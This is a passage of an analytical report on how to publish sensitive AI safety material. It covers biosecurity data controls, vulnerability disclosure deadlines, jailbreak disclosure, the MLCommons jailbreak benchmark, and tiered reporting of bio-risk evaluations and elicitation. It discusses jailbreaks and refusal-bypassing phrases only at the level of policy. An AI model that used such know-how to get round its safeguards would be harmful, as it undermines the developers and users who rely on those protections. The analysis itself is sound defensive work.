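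The 2026 policy is mainly about whether the government should pay for an experiment. ASPR says the policy is not intended to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied research. Wain-Hobson reads it as generally allowing purely computational work, unless the work leads to a dangerous agent or involves a person or institution of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

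### Two attempts at controlled access

In 2012 NSABB called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. Microsoft researchers and colleagues tried this in 2025 with a paper in *Science* about gaps in how companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. Anyone can read the paper, but IBBIS, an international biosecurity body, holds the sensitive material.

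Under this arrangement, the journal publishes the finding and someone else controls access to the details, so the journal does not have to decide who can be trusted with them. It also suits the subject because the people who most need the details, those who run or improve the screening, are fewer and easier to identify than the world's influenza scientists and health officials. But one paper is not enough to establish that the approach would work for many, and whoever holds such material must be able to judge requests for as long as it remains sensitive.

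In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a broader system for controlling data that developers could use to train AI models for biology. They argue that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data, so controlling the most dangerous data could prevent some dangerous abilities. The system divides data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from them.

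| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
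| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work inside a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and could take away only results that had passed a safety check. Health researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY, for example, lets them analyse patient records in England without exporting them. This arrangement avoids one of the problems of 2012, because experts who never receive a copy of the data cannot pass one on.

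Some early evidence supports the central assumption. Two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on data from viruses that infect people, and it improved on related tasks. Leaving data out of one model's training therefore offers limited protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on them.

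But Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels as hypotheses that still need testing. They assume that data on what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, yet some models use only sequences to predict how well viruses will thrive. If such models keep improving, data at the lower levels may need stricter controls. The proposal also covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict data that are already public.

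The proposed rules are meant to fix specific failures of earlier oversight. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise policies that depend on what scientists can "reasonably" expect from an experiment, and want rules clear enough for different people to apply in the same way. An independent board would write those rules, because NIH has often supervised scientists it also funds. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The rules would bind everyone, including companies without federal grants. Regulators would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system would work in the long run only if other countries with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules.

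Trusted research environments are promising for some AI safety material. For example, a developer could run a model on a secret set of test questions and receive only the score. These environments are much less useful for written guidance, because people have to read guidance to follow it and can remember it after their access ends. Publishers of sensitive text will therefore still have to decide which readers to trust.

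### How far the comparison holds for AI guidance

It should be easier to review AI guidance before work begins than it is to review biology research at that stage. A standards body chooses its subject, plans the document and decides when to release it, so it can decide which details to leave out before the first public draft. Early review works less well for the tests behind the guidance. Evaluators cannot know in advance which jailbreak will succeed, just as NIH did not foresee what its influenza grants would produce. But evaluators can agree before testing starts who will see a serious result and how they will store the records.

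The Fink committee could also rely on identifiable institutions. Most of the scientists it had in mind worked in laboratories that depended on federal money, which gave the government a way to enforce its rules, though the rules missed much privately funded research. Governments can also identify the largest AI developers and the bodies that write guidance, so these organisations could feasibly agree on what to publish. But people can discover a jailbreak at home and post it online without applying for a grant, submitting a plan or asking an editor. For that kind of information, a rule modelled on biosecurity would bind the organisations most likely to be careful and miss many others.

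Countermeasures to a new virus may take months or years to develop, which is one reason NSABB was willing to consider delaying publication until they were ready. The same reasoning applies to guidance on biological misuse of AI and to models that people have already downloaded. It applies less well to a jailbreak of a model that a company runs itself, because the company may be able to fix the problem, at least partly, within days. In that case a short delay may be enough, as with disclosure deadlines in computer security.

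Even after a dangerous biology paper is published, physical barriers make it harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone who read the H5N1 papers would still have needed a laboratory, materials and considerable skill. DNA companies can also refuse suspicious orders. The same barriers limit the misuse of guidance on biological risks, although AI may weaken some of them. Jailbreaks and many cyberattacks face no comparable barrier. A general chapter on biological threats may therefore be safer to publish than its subject suggests, while a page of working jailbreak prompts may need to stay private until developers have fixed the weakness, even though it would look harmless to a biosafety committee.

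## How computer security times the release of vulnerabilities

When a fix can remove most of the danger, as it may for some jailbreaks, a publisher has to decide when to release the material as well as whether to release it. Computer security researchers have argued about this decision for decades, and most now tell a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

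In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for military ciphers. One of them, which engineers call Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. This matters because an army can change a key soon after a leak, but it cannot quickly replace equipment and procedures that thousands of soldiers have learned to use.

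The principle depends on one secret, the key, so it does not support the broader claim that secrecy never helps security, though people sometimes cite it for that. It also doesn't cover a flaw in a product that people already use, where a short period of secrecy may give the maker time to fix it. A designer can even follow the principle without publishing the design, but publication lets outsiders look for mistakes.

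For AI, the principle implies that a developer should expect attackers to learn how a filter works, and should build one that still blocks them. NIST's advice to describe protections only in as much detail as leaves them effective suggests that some current safeguards would fail if attackers knew how they worked. A benchmark's secret questions are more like a key, because evaluators can replace them if they leak, though writing new ones takes effort.

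### From private report to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure usually has four steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the maker a detailed technical report and a date for publication.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and releases it to users.
3. If the deadline passes without a patch, the researcher may publish anyway.
4. If the patch arrives in time, the researcher publishes the details at once or after a delay that lets users install it.

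The best-known deadlines are those of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Project Zero (2019) explains that for more than a decade its researchers had let software makers choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Attackers were also finding some of the same flaws, so users could be in danger while they waited for a fix.

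From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero gave makers 90 days to release a patch. If they met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details. It could allow 14 extra days when a patch was nearly ready. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, before users had a patch. It rarely extended a deadline further, but it kept Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that affected much of the industry, private for 216 days.

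In July 2025 the team began announcing flaws before the deadline. Within about a week of reporting one, it would name the maker and the product and give the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) explained that fixes often stall between companies. The maker of a graphics chip, for example, may finish a patch that phone manufacturers have yet to include in their own updates. With an early notice, they know to expect the patch. Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers because they contain no technical details.

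He is probably right about a single notice, since everyone expects complex software to have flaws, but a long list reveals more. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unfixed flaws that were still within their deadlines, 25 of them in Apple's image codecs, the software that reads picture files. An attacker could infer that this software was worth examining. That is an attention hazard, though a small one if skilled attackers were already examining it.

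### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero replaced this policy on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker had fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The team also dropped the 14 extra days and the 30-day wait after a patch. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and rare exceptions like the one for Spectre remain possible.

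Silvanovich attributes the change to AI. Language models help attackers find flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret until the deadline. Models can also identify a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting another month to publish the details gives users little protection. And they have raised the number of flaws the team finds in some products from a few a year to several a week, which leaves no time to negotiate over whether each one counts as fixed.

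Some invented numbers illustrate why the first reason matters. If attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a reported flaw, the flaw has a 94% chance of staying secret for three months. If the monthly chance is 20%, the chance of it staying secret that long falls to 51%. With a one-month deadline, the flaw would have an 80% chance of staying secret until the deadline, but users benefit only if the maker can produce a patch in a month.

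Anthropic, which uses its models to find flaws in other people's software, is also shortening its disclosure deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company says different people are finding the same flaw more often. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in shared technical specifications.

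Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, a delay that Project Zero now considers pointless. Anthropic also sets the deadline by severity. Silvanovich objects to this because severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. She is right about discovery, but the expected harm depends on both. A maker with more reports than its staff can handle should still fix the worst flaws first, and some makers told Project Zero that a strict deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported ahead of more severe ones. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws found by AI lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first.

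Many makers would struggle to meet a 30-day deadline today. Of the 57 closed reports on Project Zero's 2026 list, 19 took 30 days or less. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". The article also reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025.

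If makers do not fix flaws faster, Project Zero will publish many more unfixed flaws than before. It used to argue that publishing them barely helped attackers, because there were few cases and turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort. AI reduces the skill and effort needed, and a 30-day deadline may increase the number of cases. The team's good record before 2026 is therefore only limited evidence that the new policy will be safe.

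### Whether publication leads to more attacks

Arguments about deadlines often rest on assumptions about how attackers behave. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to measure this behavior in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which made attacks easier to identify. During nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, they compared the honeypots' traffic with known patterns of attack on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of these flaws were still secret, some were public but had no patch, and others were public and had a patch.

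Their estimates depend heavily on the method. The table gives the change in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | Releasing a patch for a public flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes between groups of flaws | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Regression that controls for fixed differences between flaws | +0.11 | +0.17 |

Both methods suggest that publication increases attacks, though the plausible range for the first estimate is about 0.1 to 1.4. Their results conflict on whether a patch reduces attacks on a flaw that is already public. A third model, which accounted for how long each flaw and patch had been public, estimated that a patch prevented about 31 attacks a day. That figure is hard to reconcile with the raw averages, which were below one attack a day for secret, public and patched flaws alike. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked at all, so a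 few frequently attacked ones could strongly affect the results.

Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published if it had a patch, and 40 days if it did not. They thought attackers were learning from the patches. This is early support for Silvanovich's view that a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, although the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways.

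*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that researchers had disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the possible targets and were more likely to begin on any given day. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total number of attacks did not change, because attackers were active earlier and for a shorter time. If so, the harm from full disclosure depends on how many users have protected themselves before the early attacks arrive.

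Publishing exploit code, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, may be riskier than publishing a description of the flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on an analysis of 473 flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. When exploit code came out before a patch, criminals got a head start, and the code did not seem to make companies treat the problem as more urgent. But the analysis covered only flaws that attackers had exploited, so it cannot show how often published code leads to an attack.

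### Whether publication speeds up fixes

The main argument for publishing vulnerabilities is that it makes companies fix them. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), using records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies also patched severe flaws faster than other flaws.

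Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long flaws in the team's data from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and used the plot to question the common belief that publicity makes companies patch faster. A simple plot like this can mislead, because if researchers tended to report the most severe flaws privately, companies would fix the privately reported flaws faster even if publicity had no effect on patching speed.

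Project Zero says that one company responded 40% faster to its reports over seven years and that another doubled how often it released security updates. Both changes are consistent with the disclosure deadline working, but Project Zero chose the examples and had no comparison group.

The results on speed conflict less than they appear to, because Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied how soon a software maker released a patch after a flaw became public, whereas the Kenna analysis looked at exploit code that was available before any patch. A credible threat to publish could make a software maker release a patch sooner, while exploit code released too early mostly helps criminals. This favours setting a firm deadline for publishing a description of the flaw and waiting longer to publish the code. Project Zero has argued against separating the two, because its sample code usually needs much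 more work before anyone can attack with it, and defenders can use it to test whether a fix works. AI coding tools probably weaken the first reason, by reducing that work, but not the second.

### What is different about AI flaws

Many AI flaws lack the complete, quickly installed patch that makes disclosure work well for ordinary software.

A jailbreak may have no complete fix. Suppose retraining the model cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5%. An attacker who can try 50 times would still probably succeed, even though the developer could reasonably call the problem fixed. Somebody has to decide how low the rate must fall before publication, and test whether slightly different prompts work better.

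A single jailbreak may work on models from several companies. If a researcher tells only one company, the others stay exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities with each other, but small developers outside the group may need it just as much.

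Timing disclosure is harder still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a jailbreak published after 90 days would work on existing copies as well as it did on the first day. Ordinary software has a similar problem with users who never install updates, but most people want the updates. Someone who keeps an old model because its safeguards are weak has no reason to replace it.

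Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a reporting system for such flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted researchers to use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers could reproduce each flaw and decide how urgent it was. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone whose systems might be affected.

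The first two proposals have few obvious drawbacks. A broad programme gives researchers somewhere to report problems that may not be security flaws in the usual sense, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. Legal protection matters because testing safeguards can look like a breach of the developer's terms of use.

The third is more difficult. It addresses flaws that affect many companies, but a central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be valuable to attackers, and Project Zero's experience suggests that wide sharing causes leaks. Sending each developer only what it needs to test its own models would reduce the risk. A general description may be enough for some flaws, but developers will need the exact prompt for others. Better reporting does not settle when the researcher should publish, which depends on how well the developers' fixes work.

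### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Disclosure rules are harder to apply to a benchmark than to a single flaw. MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, published a benchmark that measures how well models withstand known jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the overall share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%.

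As Maple and colleagues point out, a benchmark compares products in public, whereas a vulnerability report describes one defect. Readers need evidence that the comparison is fair, and companies that score badly have reason to dispute it. The usual process of reporting a flaw and waiting for a fix would also interfere with the measurement. If developers received the test prompts and trained their models to refuse them before publication, the scores would show which developers had prepared for the test.

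MLCommons therefore publishes summary results and keeps the detailed evidence for authorised reviewers.

| Material | Public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each model | Overall grade and drop in safety under attack | Scores by type of harm or type of attack |
| Results across all models | Averages by type of harm and type of attack | Individual prompts and responses |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, prompts and code |
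| Automated scoring | Stages, rules and measured error rates | The models used, their instructions and the exact thresholds |

There are three reasons for the restrictions. Exact prompts could help attackers, and could also help developers train for the test without making their models safer in general. The third reason is that scores for individual types of harm may be inaccurate, because the benchmark has only 24 original requests for each type and the automated scoring makes more mistakes than MLCommons considers acceptable. MLCommons has therefore decided not to publish a model's score on a type of harm until it can give a margin of error that reflects those mistakes.

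MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than its typical harm. On weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to keep publishing nothing more detailed than averages across all models. However, it expects to publish scores for individual models on child sexual exploitation content once they are accurate enough. Such content has no lawful use, but child-safety experts said the scores would help organisations that respond to this abuse. Before publication, MLCommons sent preliminary results and the proposed release rules to its working group and outside experts.

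The policy is sensible for open-weight models because a deadline would not make the prompts safe, but it has drawbacks. A hospital choosing between two models can compare their overall results but cannot see which is more likely to give harmful answers about suicide. An attacker can use the same results to choose the weaker model. Judging material by its worst realistic harm also makes it easy to neglect what readers lose, although the child-safety decision shows that MLCommons considered their needs.

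The strength of the results also depends on who checks the restricted evidence. Maple and colleagues say that verification should not rely only on developers' own reports, and that MLCommons keeps the complete records for auditors and trusted researchers. So far, this access has included one member organisation's review of how the attacks were implemented. That review is useful, but one from outside the consortium would give readers more reason to trust the results.

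### Which contents of guidance suit a deadline

A disclosure deadline makes sense when a fix removes most of the hazard. Before setting a deadline for a passage of guidance, a publisher should ask what would make that passage less dangerous and whether anyone can do it.

| Content | What would reduce the hazard | Suitable timing |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw in an AI product | A patch that users install | A short fixed deadline |
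| Jailbreak prompts for a model that its developer hosts | Filters or retraining that also stop close variants | After retesting, with a deadline to keep the developer moving |
| Jailbreak prompts for an open-weight model | People ceasing to use the vulnerable copies | No fixed date; publish a general description first |
| Elicitation settings | Withdrawal of the model, if the settings do not work on its successors | Review when the model is withdrawn |
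| Harmless test questions | No hazard to reduce, but publication spoils the test | When evaluators retire the test |
| A detailed route to biological harm | Better defences, which may take years | No deadline; decide whether to publish it at all |

Most guidance is not in the table because it needs no delay. Waiting 90 days would not make advice on keeping records or assigning responsibility any safer. The table also covers only hazards from accurate information, so a publisher should correct misleading advice immediately.

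Jailbreak prompts for hosted models are the closest match to software vulnerabilities, but only if somebody checks the fix. A publisher could give developers 45 days, retest the prompts and some close variants, and then publish as examples the ones that no longer work. If a developer has done nothing by the deadline, the publisher can report that the weakness remains unfixed while withholding the prompts. This puts some pressure on the developer without giving attackers the text to copy. This approach would not work for a flaw so simple that a description is enough to exploit it.

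Elicitation settings, which bring out more of a model's abilities, can seem specific to one model but may work equally well on its replacement. If they do, withdrawing the old model removes little of the hazard. The publisher should test the settings on the newer model before releasing them.

When no fix is expected, a publisher can still set a review date, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes for restricted research. For jailbreak prompts that work on an open-weight model, the publisher might check every six months whether people still use the model and whether the prompts have appeared elsewhere.

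## Which parts of an AI safety document go to which readers

Publishing on a deadline gives everyone the same text on the same day. When no fix is likely to make the text safe, a publisher can use *tiered disclosure*, which gives different readers different levels of detail. NSABB wanted something like this for the bird flu papers in 2012, but officials could not provide it. Tiered disclosure may be easier for tests of AI models, because many of the people who need the details work for a small number of developers, governments and testing organisations.

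### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is an industry brief from March 2025. It covers tests of whether an AI model could help somebody misuse biology, including benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. The brief sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers and marks eight that may change tier depending on the test results.

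| Tier | Normally stays in this tier | May move, depending on the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; techniques for improving the model's performance |
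| 3. Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The public tier describes what kind of test the developer ran and roughly how well the model did. A report on a benchmark should include one example question, with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, removed. A report on a study with human participants should include their training in biology, their experience with AI, and how well people did without the model.

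Trusted networks may include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and organisations that coordinate the sharing. They can receive a full threat model, although the Frontier Model Forum would keep most of the detail private for the most severe threats. The Forum's brief does not explain how someone joins a trusted network, so a small developer or an academic critic of the industry could have a good reason to read something but no obvious way to request it.

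The private tier is for people who need the information to protect a particular model, such as its developer, the evaluators who tested it or a national security agency. Details of a weakness can go to more people after a fix or after a set time. The brief gives 12 months as an example, much longer than the 30 to 90 days common in computer security. Before then, trusted networks may learn that a model is exploitable, but not which model or how.

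Developers keep training data private partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because it is commercially valuable. They may still announce that they left a whole subject, such as virology, out of that data. The brief draws on discussions with experts but reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies.

The Forum wants information shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard. Test results can also affect items that the main list treats as fixed. According to the footnotes, a developer may decide after seeing the results to hide the branch of biology it tested or to describe the participants only in general terms.

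The brief is not entirely consistent about when to name models. One passage favours naming a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem. Another says a developer should not name a model if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. Both passages could apply to the same model, and the brief does not say which takes priority.

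### When a developer says a model cannot do something

Developers sometimes justify releasing a model by claiming that it lacks a dangerous capability. The Forum reports that some experts want developers who make this claim to be more open about every kind of information. These experts argue that because the tests found the capability missing, a description of the tests should contain less that anyone could misuse. They also think outsiders need more detail to review the claim.

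The argument about misuse assumes that the claim is true. A model may score badly because it lacks the capability or because the evaluators failed to bring it out, and the score alone does not show which. If the evaluators failed, a detailed report would save attackers a little time by showing them some methods that do not work, but it would also let other evaluators notice the mistake. A stronger objection to openness is that methods that fail on one model may work on its replacement.

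If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Asking for less public proof makes some sense here, because a developer has less reason to exaggerate a danger that would oblige it to add safeguards. However, an alarming result can also be good publicity.

### NIST's two lists

The appendix on chemical and biological misuse in NIST's AI 800-1 gives examples of what developers might share after assessing these risks. It mainly distinguishes how the developer assessed the risk from what the developer found.

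The public may benefit from knowing the general framework for building threat profiles, the broad categories of attacker and the overall approach to estimating risk. A developer can also explain how it chose its expert panels and which aspects of an attacker's capability it considered, such as scientific expertise and access to materials. It can name the factors it used to rank scenarios, such as the severity of the harm and how much the model would add to what an attacker could already do.

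NIST advises more care with detailed scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm, information about specific pathogens, detailed ways of obtaining a dangerous agent, the steps of an attack, and risk estimates for particular scenarios, even estimates without numbers. NIST suggests that a limited group may be a better audience for this material. It leaves each decision to the developer, who may consult the US government about sensitive findings.

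A developer following these lists could say that it ranked its scenarios by severity and likelihood without saying which scenario ranked highest. This would withhold the part most useful to an attacker, but outsiders couldn't judge whether the ranking was sensible.

NIST is more open to publishing details of tests than of risk assessments. The same appendix says that developers can describe their test methods in public reports. For a benchmark, this can include how they wrote and checked the questions. When experts grade a model's answers, it can include the experts' backgrounds and the scoring rules. The Forum would keep the most detailed methods within trusted networks, and it says that those used in uplift studies should stay there or remain private.

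### What STREAM asks developers to publish

A third scheme starts from what an outsider needs in order to judge a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for describing chemical and biological tests in model reports. They revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The 28 criteria cover six subjects:

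- Relevance: the capability and threat model behind the test, the scores that would show the capability is present or absent, and an example question with an answer.
- Construction and grading: the number and format of the questions, who prepared the answers or scoring rules, and how consistently the graders applied them.
- Elicitation: the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and what evaluators did to bring out its best performance.
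- Performance: the main scores, their margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Comparison: how well people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison and what readers should use instead.
- Interpretation: the developer's conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, likely progress in the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results, and any important disagreements.

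A reviewer gives the report one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion that applies. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. The score measures how well the developer described the test, so a poor test can score highly if the report describes its faults, and a high score does not mean the model is safe.

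McCaslin and colleagues do not expect developers to publish dangerous details. They removed or changed criteria that their advisers considered sensitive, and offer two ways to handle what remains.

*Redaction* means removing the sensitive part and leaving the rest. One invented example blacks out the name of a pathogen and every laboratory step in a test question and its answer, but leaves the outline of the task and the approximate length of the missing passages. It also states that the question is about as hard as a typical one in the test. Readers can see how hard the question is without learning how to answer it.

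The other remedy is *attestation*, a published statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld material and gives its conclusions. The developer shares the details with a party such as a government AI safety institute, then discloses this in the model report and includes the institute's statement. A developer that does all this loses no points for the omission.

Attestation is particularly useful when a redacted passage would give readers too little information. A developer might say that its staff spent 240 hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, without revealing the methods they used. An institute that has seen those methods can tell readers whether they were good. A statement confirming only that the institute received a file would add very little.

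### The disagreement over elicitation

The schemes overlap on much of what to publish, including the general design, the participants and an example task. They differ most clearly on elicitation.

The Forum assigns details of elicitation to trusted networks because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous capabilities and help people misuse a model. It says in a footnote that many experts would make these details public, but that there was not enough agreement to do so. It suggests that public reports give the hours spent on elicitation or a general principle, such as letting the model use other software.

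Under STREAM, a developer must list the elicitation methods used for each test to earn any credit for describing elicitation. The list covers how evaluators wrote the prompts, whether the model could search the web and whether they kept only the best of several answers. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it designed the prompts, with examples if possible, and state the limits on the model's time or output. If it trained the model further for the test, it must describe the training data.

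McCaslin and colleagues want this detail because elicitation can greatly change a score. They cite research in which a single technique could raise a model's benchmark results to rival those of a significantly larger model. In their invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional supporting software. When evaluators also give it more computing power and keep the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. A reader who saw only the lowest figure would underestimate the model by about 16 percentage points, but the full results would also show an attacker which changes were worth making.

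The two positions are closer in practice than their rules suggest, since STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive elicitation details and the Forum lets it publish general ones. They differ mainly in what the developer must provide to the public when it withholds details. Under STREAM, an independent party must have examined the withheld details and made a statement that the public can read. Under the Forum's scheme, the developer can share the details with a trusted network without telling the public whether anyone there found a problem.

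Some of the detail that STREAM requests is also unlikely to be new to an attacker. Anyone who uses these models knows that web searches or repeated attempts can produce a better answer, so developers have little reason to hide that evaluators used them. A prompt that took specialists weeks to develop or a dataset that made the model better at biology is more sensitive. Developers could publish the ordinary settings in every report and use attestation for the specialised ones. Outsiders would then have most of what they need to spot a weak test, although they could not repeat the test exactly.

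Recommendations also differ on who should see a developer's interpretation of its test results. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to explain how each test influenced their conclusion and what would have changed their minds. The Forum allows a general account in public but reserves detailed interpretation for trusted networks. The case for publication is stronger here because a developer can usually explain its reasoning without describing a dangerous procedure.

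### A worked example

A hypothetical study shows how the schemes would treat the same material. A developer recruits 200 adults who have never worked in a laboratory. Half can use the internet and an AI model called Model A, and the other half can use only the internet. Everyone has five days to grow baker's yeast without contamination by other microbes, a harmless task meant to measure basic laboratory skill.

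The developer writes a standard opening prompt for participants and connects the model to a camera so it can comment on their samples. The developer also writes a detailed scenario describing who might misuse such skills and how. Participants' photographs and notes form an unpublished dataset.

In the first version, 31 of the 100 people with Model A succeed, compared with 29 of the 100 without it. The table shows what would probably happen to each item. The table involves some judgement, because NIST's lists mainly concern risk assessments, and McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for benchmarks and warn that it is not enough for uplift studies.

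| Item | Frontier Model Forum | NIST draft | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and participants | Public | Can go in a public report | Public |
| Name of the model | Public | No specific advice | Public, with the exact version |
| Yeast task | Public | No specific advice | Public, as an example |
| Detailed misuse scenario | Trusted networks | Limited group | Only the type of attacker, route to misuse and capability |
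| Opening prompt and camera settings | Trusted networks, with a general description in public | Other companies in the supply chain, as appropriate | Public, or withheld with an attestation |
| Success rates | Public | No specific advice | Public, with a margin of error |
| Detailed interpretation | Trusted networks | Limited group if it estimates the risk of a scenario | Public |
| Photographs and notes | Private | No specific advice | Not required |

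The difference is only two percentage points, and the plausible range runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 15. NIST advises making uplift studies large enough to rule out a worrying effect. If the developer would worry about a gain of ten points, it cannot use this study to claim that the model gives beginners no meaningful help. Readers could see this uncertainty under the Forum's scheme, which makes limitations public, and under STREAM, which requires reporting the margin of error.

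NIST also recommends looking at the most successful participants, because a modest average can hide a large benefit to a few people. If five people with Model A finished in a single day and nobody else did, a public report of only the average would be accurate but would omit the most interesting result.

Now suppose that 62 of the 100 people with Model A succeed, while the other group's result stays at 29. The gain is 33 points, with a plausible range of 20 to 46. All three schemes still allow the developer to publish the design, although the Forum would allow less detail about the participants. The yeast task can also stay public because it is still harmless.

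Under the Forum's scheme, the developer may limit other details to fewer readers. If Model A is not yet available to the public, the developer might leave out its name. It might also replace the success rates with a statement that the risk is high, and withhold any analysis showing which steps the model helped with most. If participants had found a phrase that stopped the model from refusing requests, the developer would keep the phrase private until it had fixed the weakness.

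NIST has no separate list for alarming results, but a large effect may produce more of the material NIST treats as sensitive. The developer might raise its risk estimate for the detailed scenario or discover a new way the model could contribute to harm, and would then have more reason to consult the government before publishing.

STREAM's requirements do not change with the result. The developer should still publish the success rates, the margin of error and its conclusion about the risk. It could withhold the opening prompt if it reasonably thought the prompt would help somebody with a more dangerous task. It would then have to give the prompt to an independent party and include that party's statement.

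### How withholding can reveal the result

A rule that restricts only alarming results has the same weakness as a blacked-out paragraph, because readers can learn from the omission. Suppose the developer runs 100 such studies and ten of them find a large effect. It publishes its opening prompt after the other 90 studies but withholds it after those ten. Anybody who notices a missing prompt knows the study found a large effect, even if the developer has not published the success rates.

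The inference is weaker if the developer sometimes withholds prompts for commercial reasons. If it also withholds 18 of the 90 prompts from studies that found little or no effect, 28 prompts are missing, and ten of them come from studies that found a large effect.

| What the developer does | Missing prompts | Share of them from studies with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the prompt only after a large effect | 10 | 100% |
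| Also withholds 18 others for commercial reasons | 28 | 36% |
| Withholds the prompt after every study | 100 | 10% |

Even in the middle case, a study that omits its prompt is more than three times as likely to have found a large effect as a study chosen at random. An attacker could use this to decide which model to investigate. Customers and regulators can make the same inference, so a developer that omits a prompt to hide an embarrassing result may not succeed.

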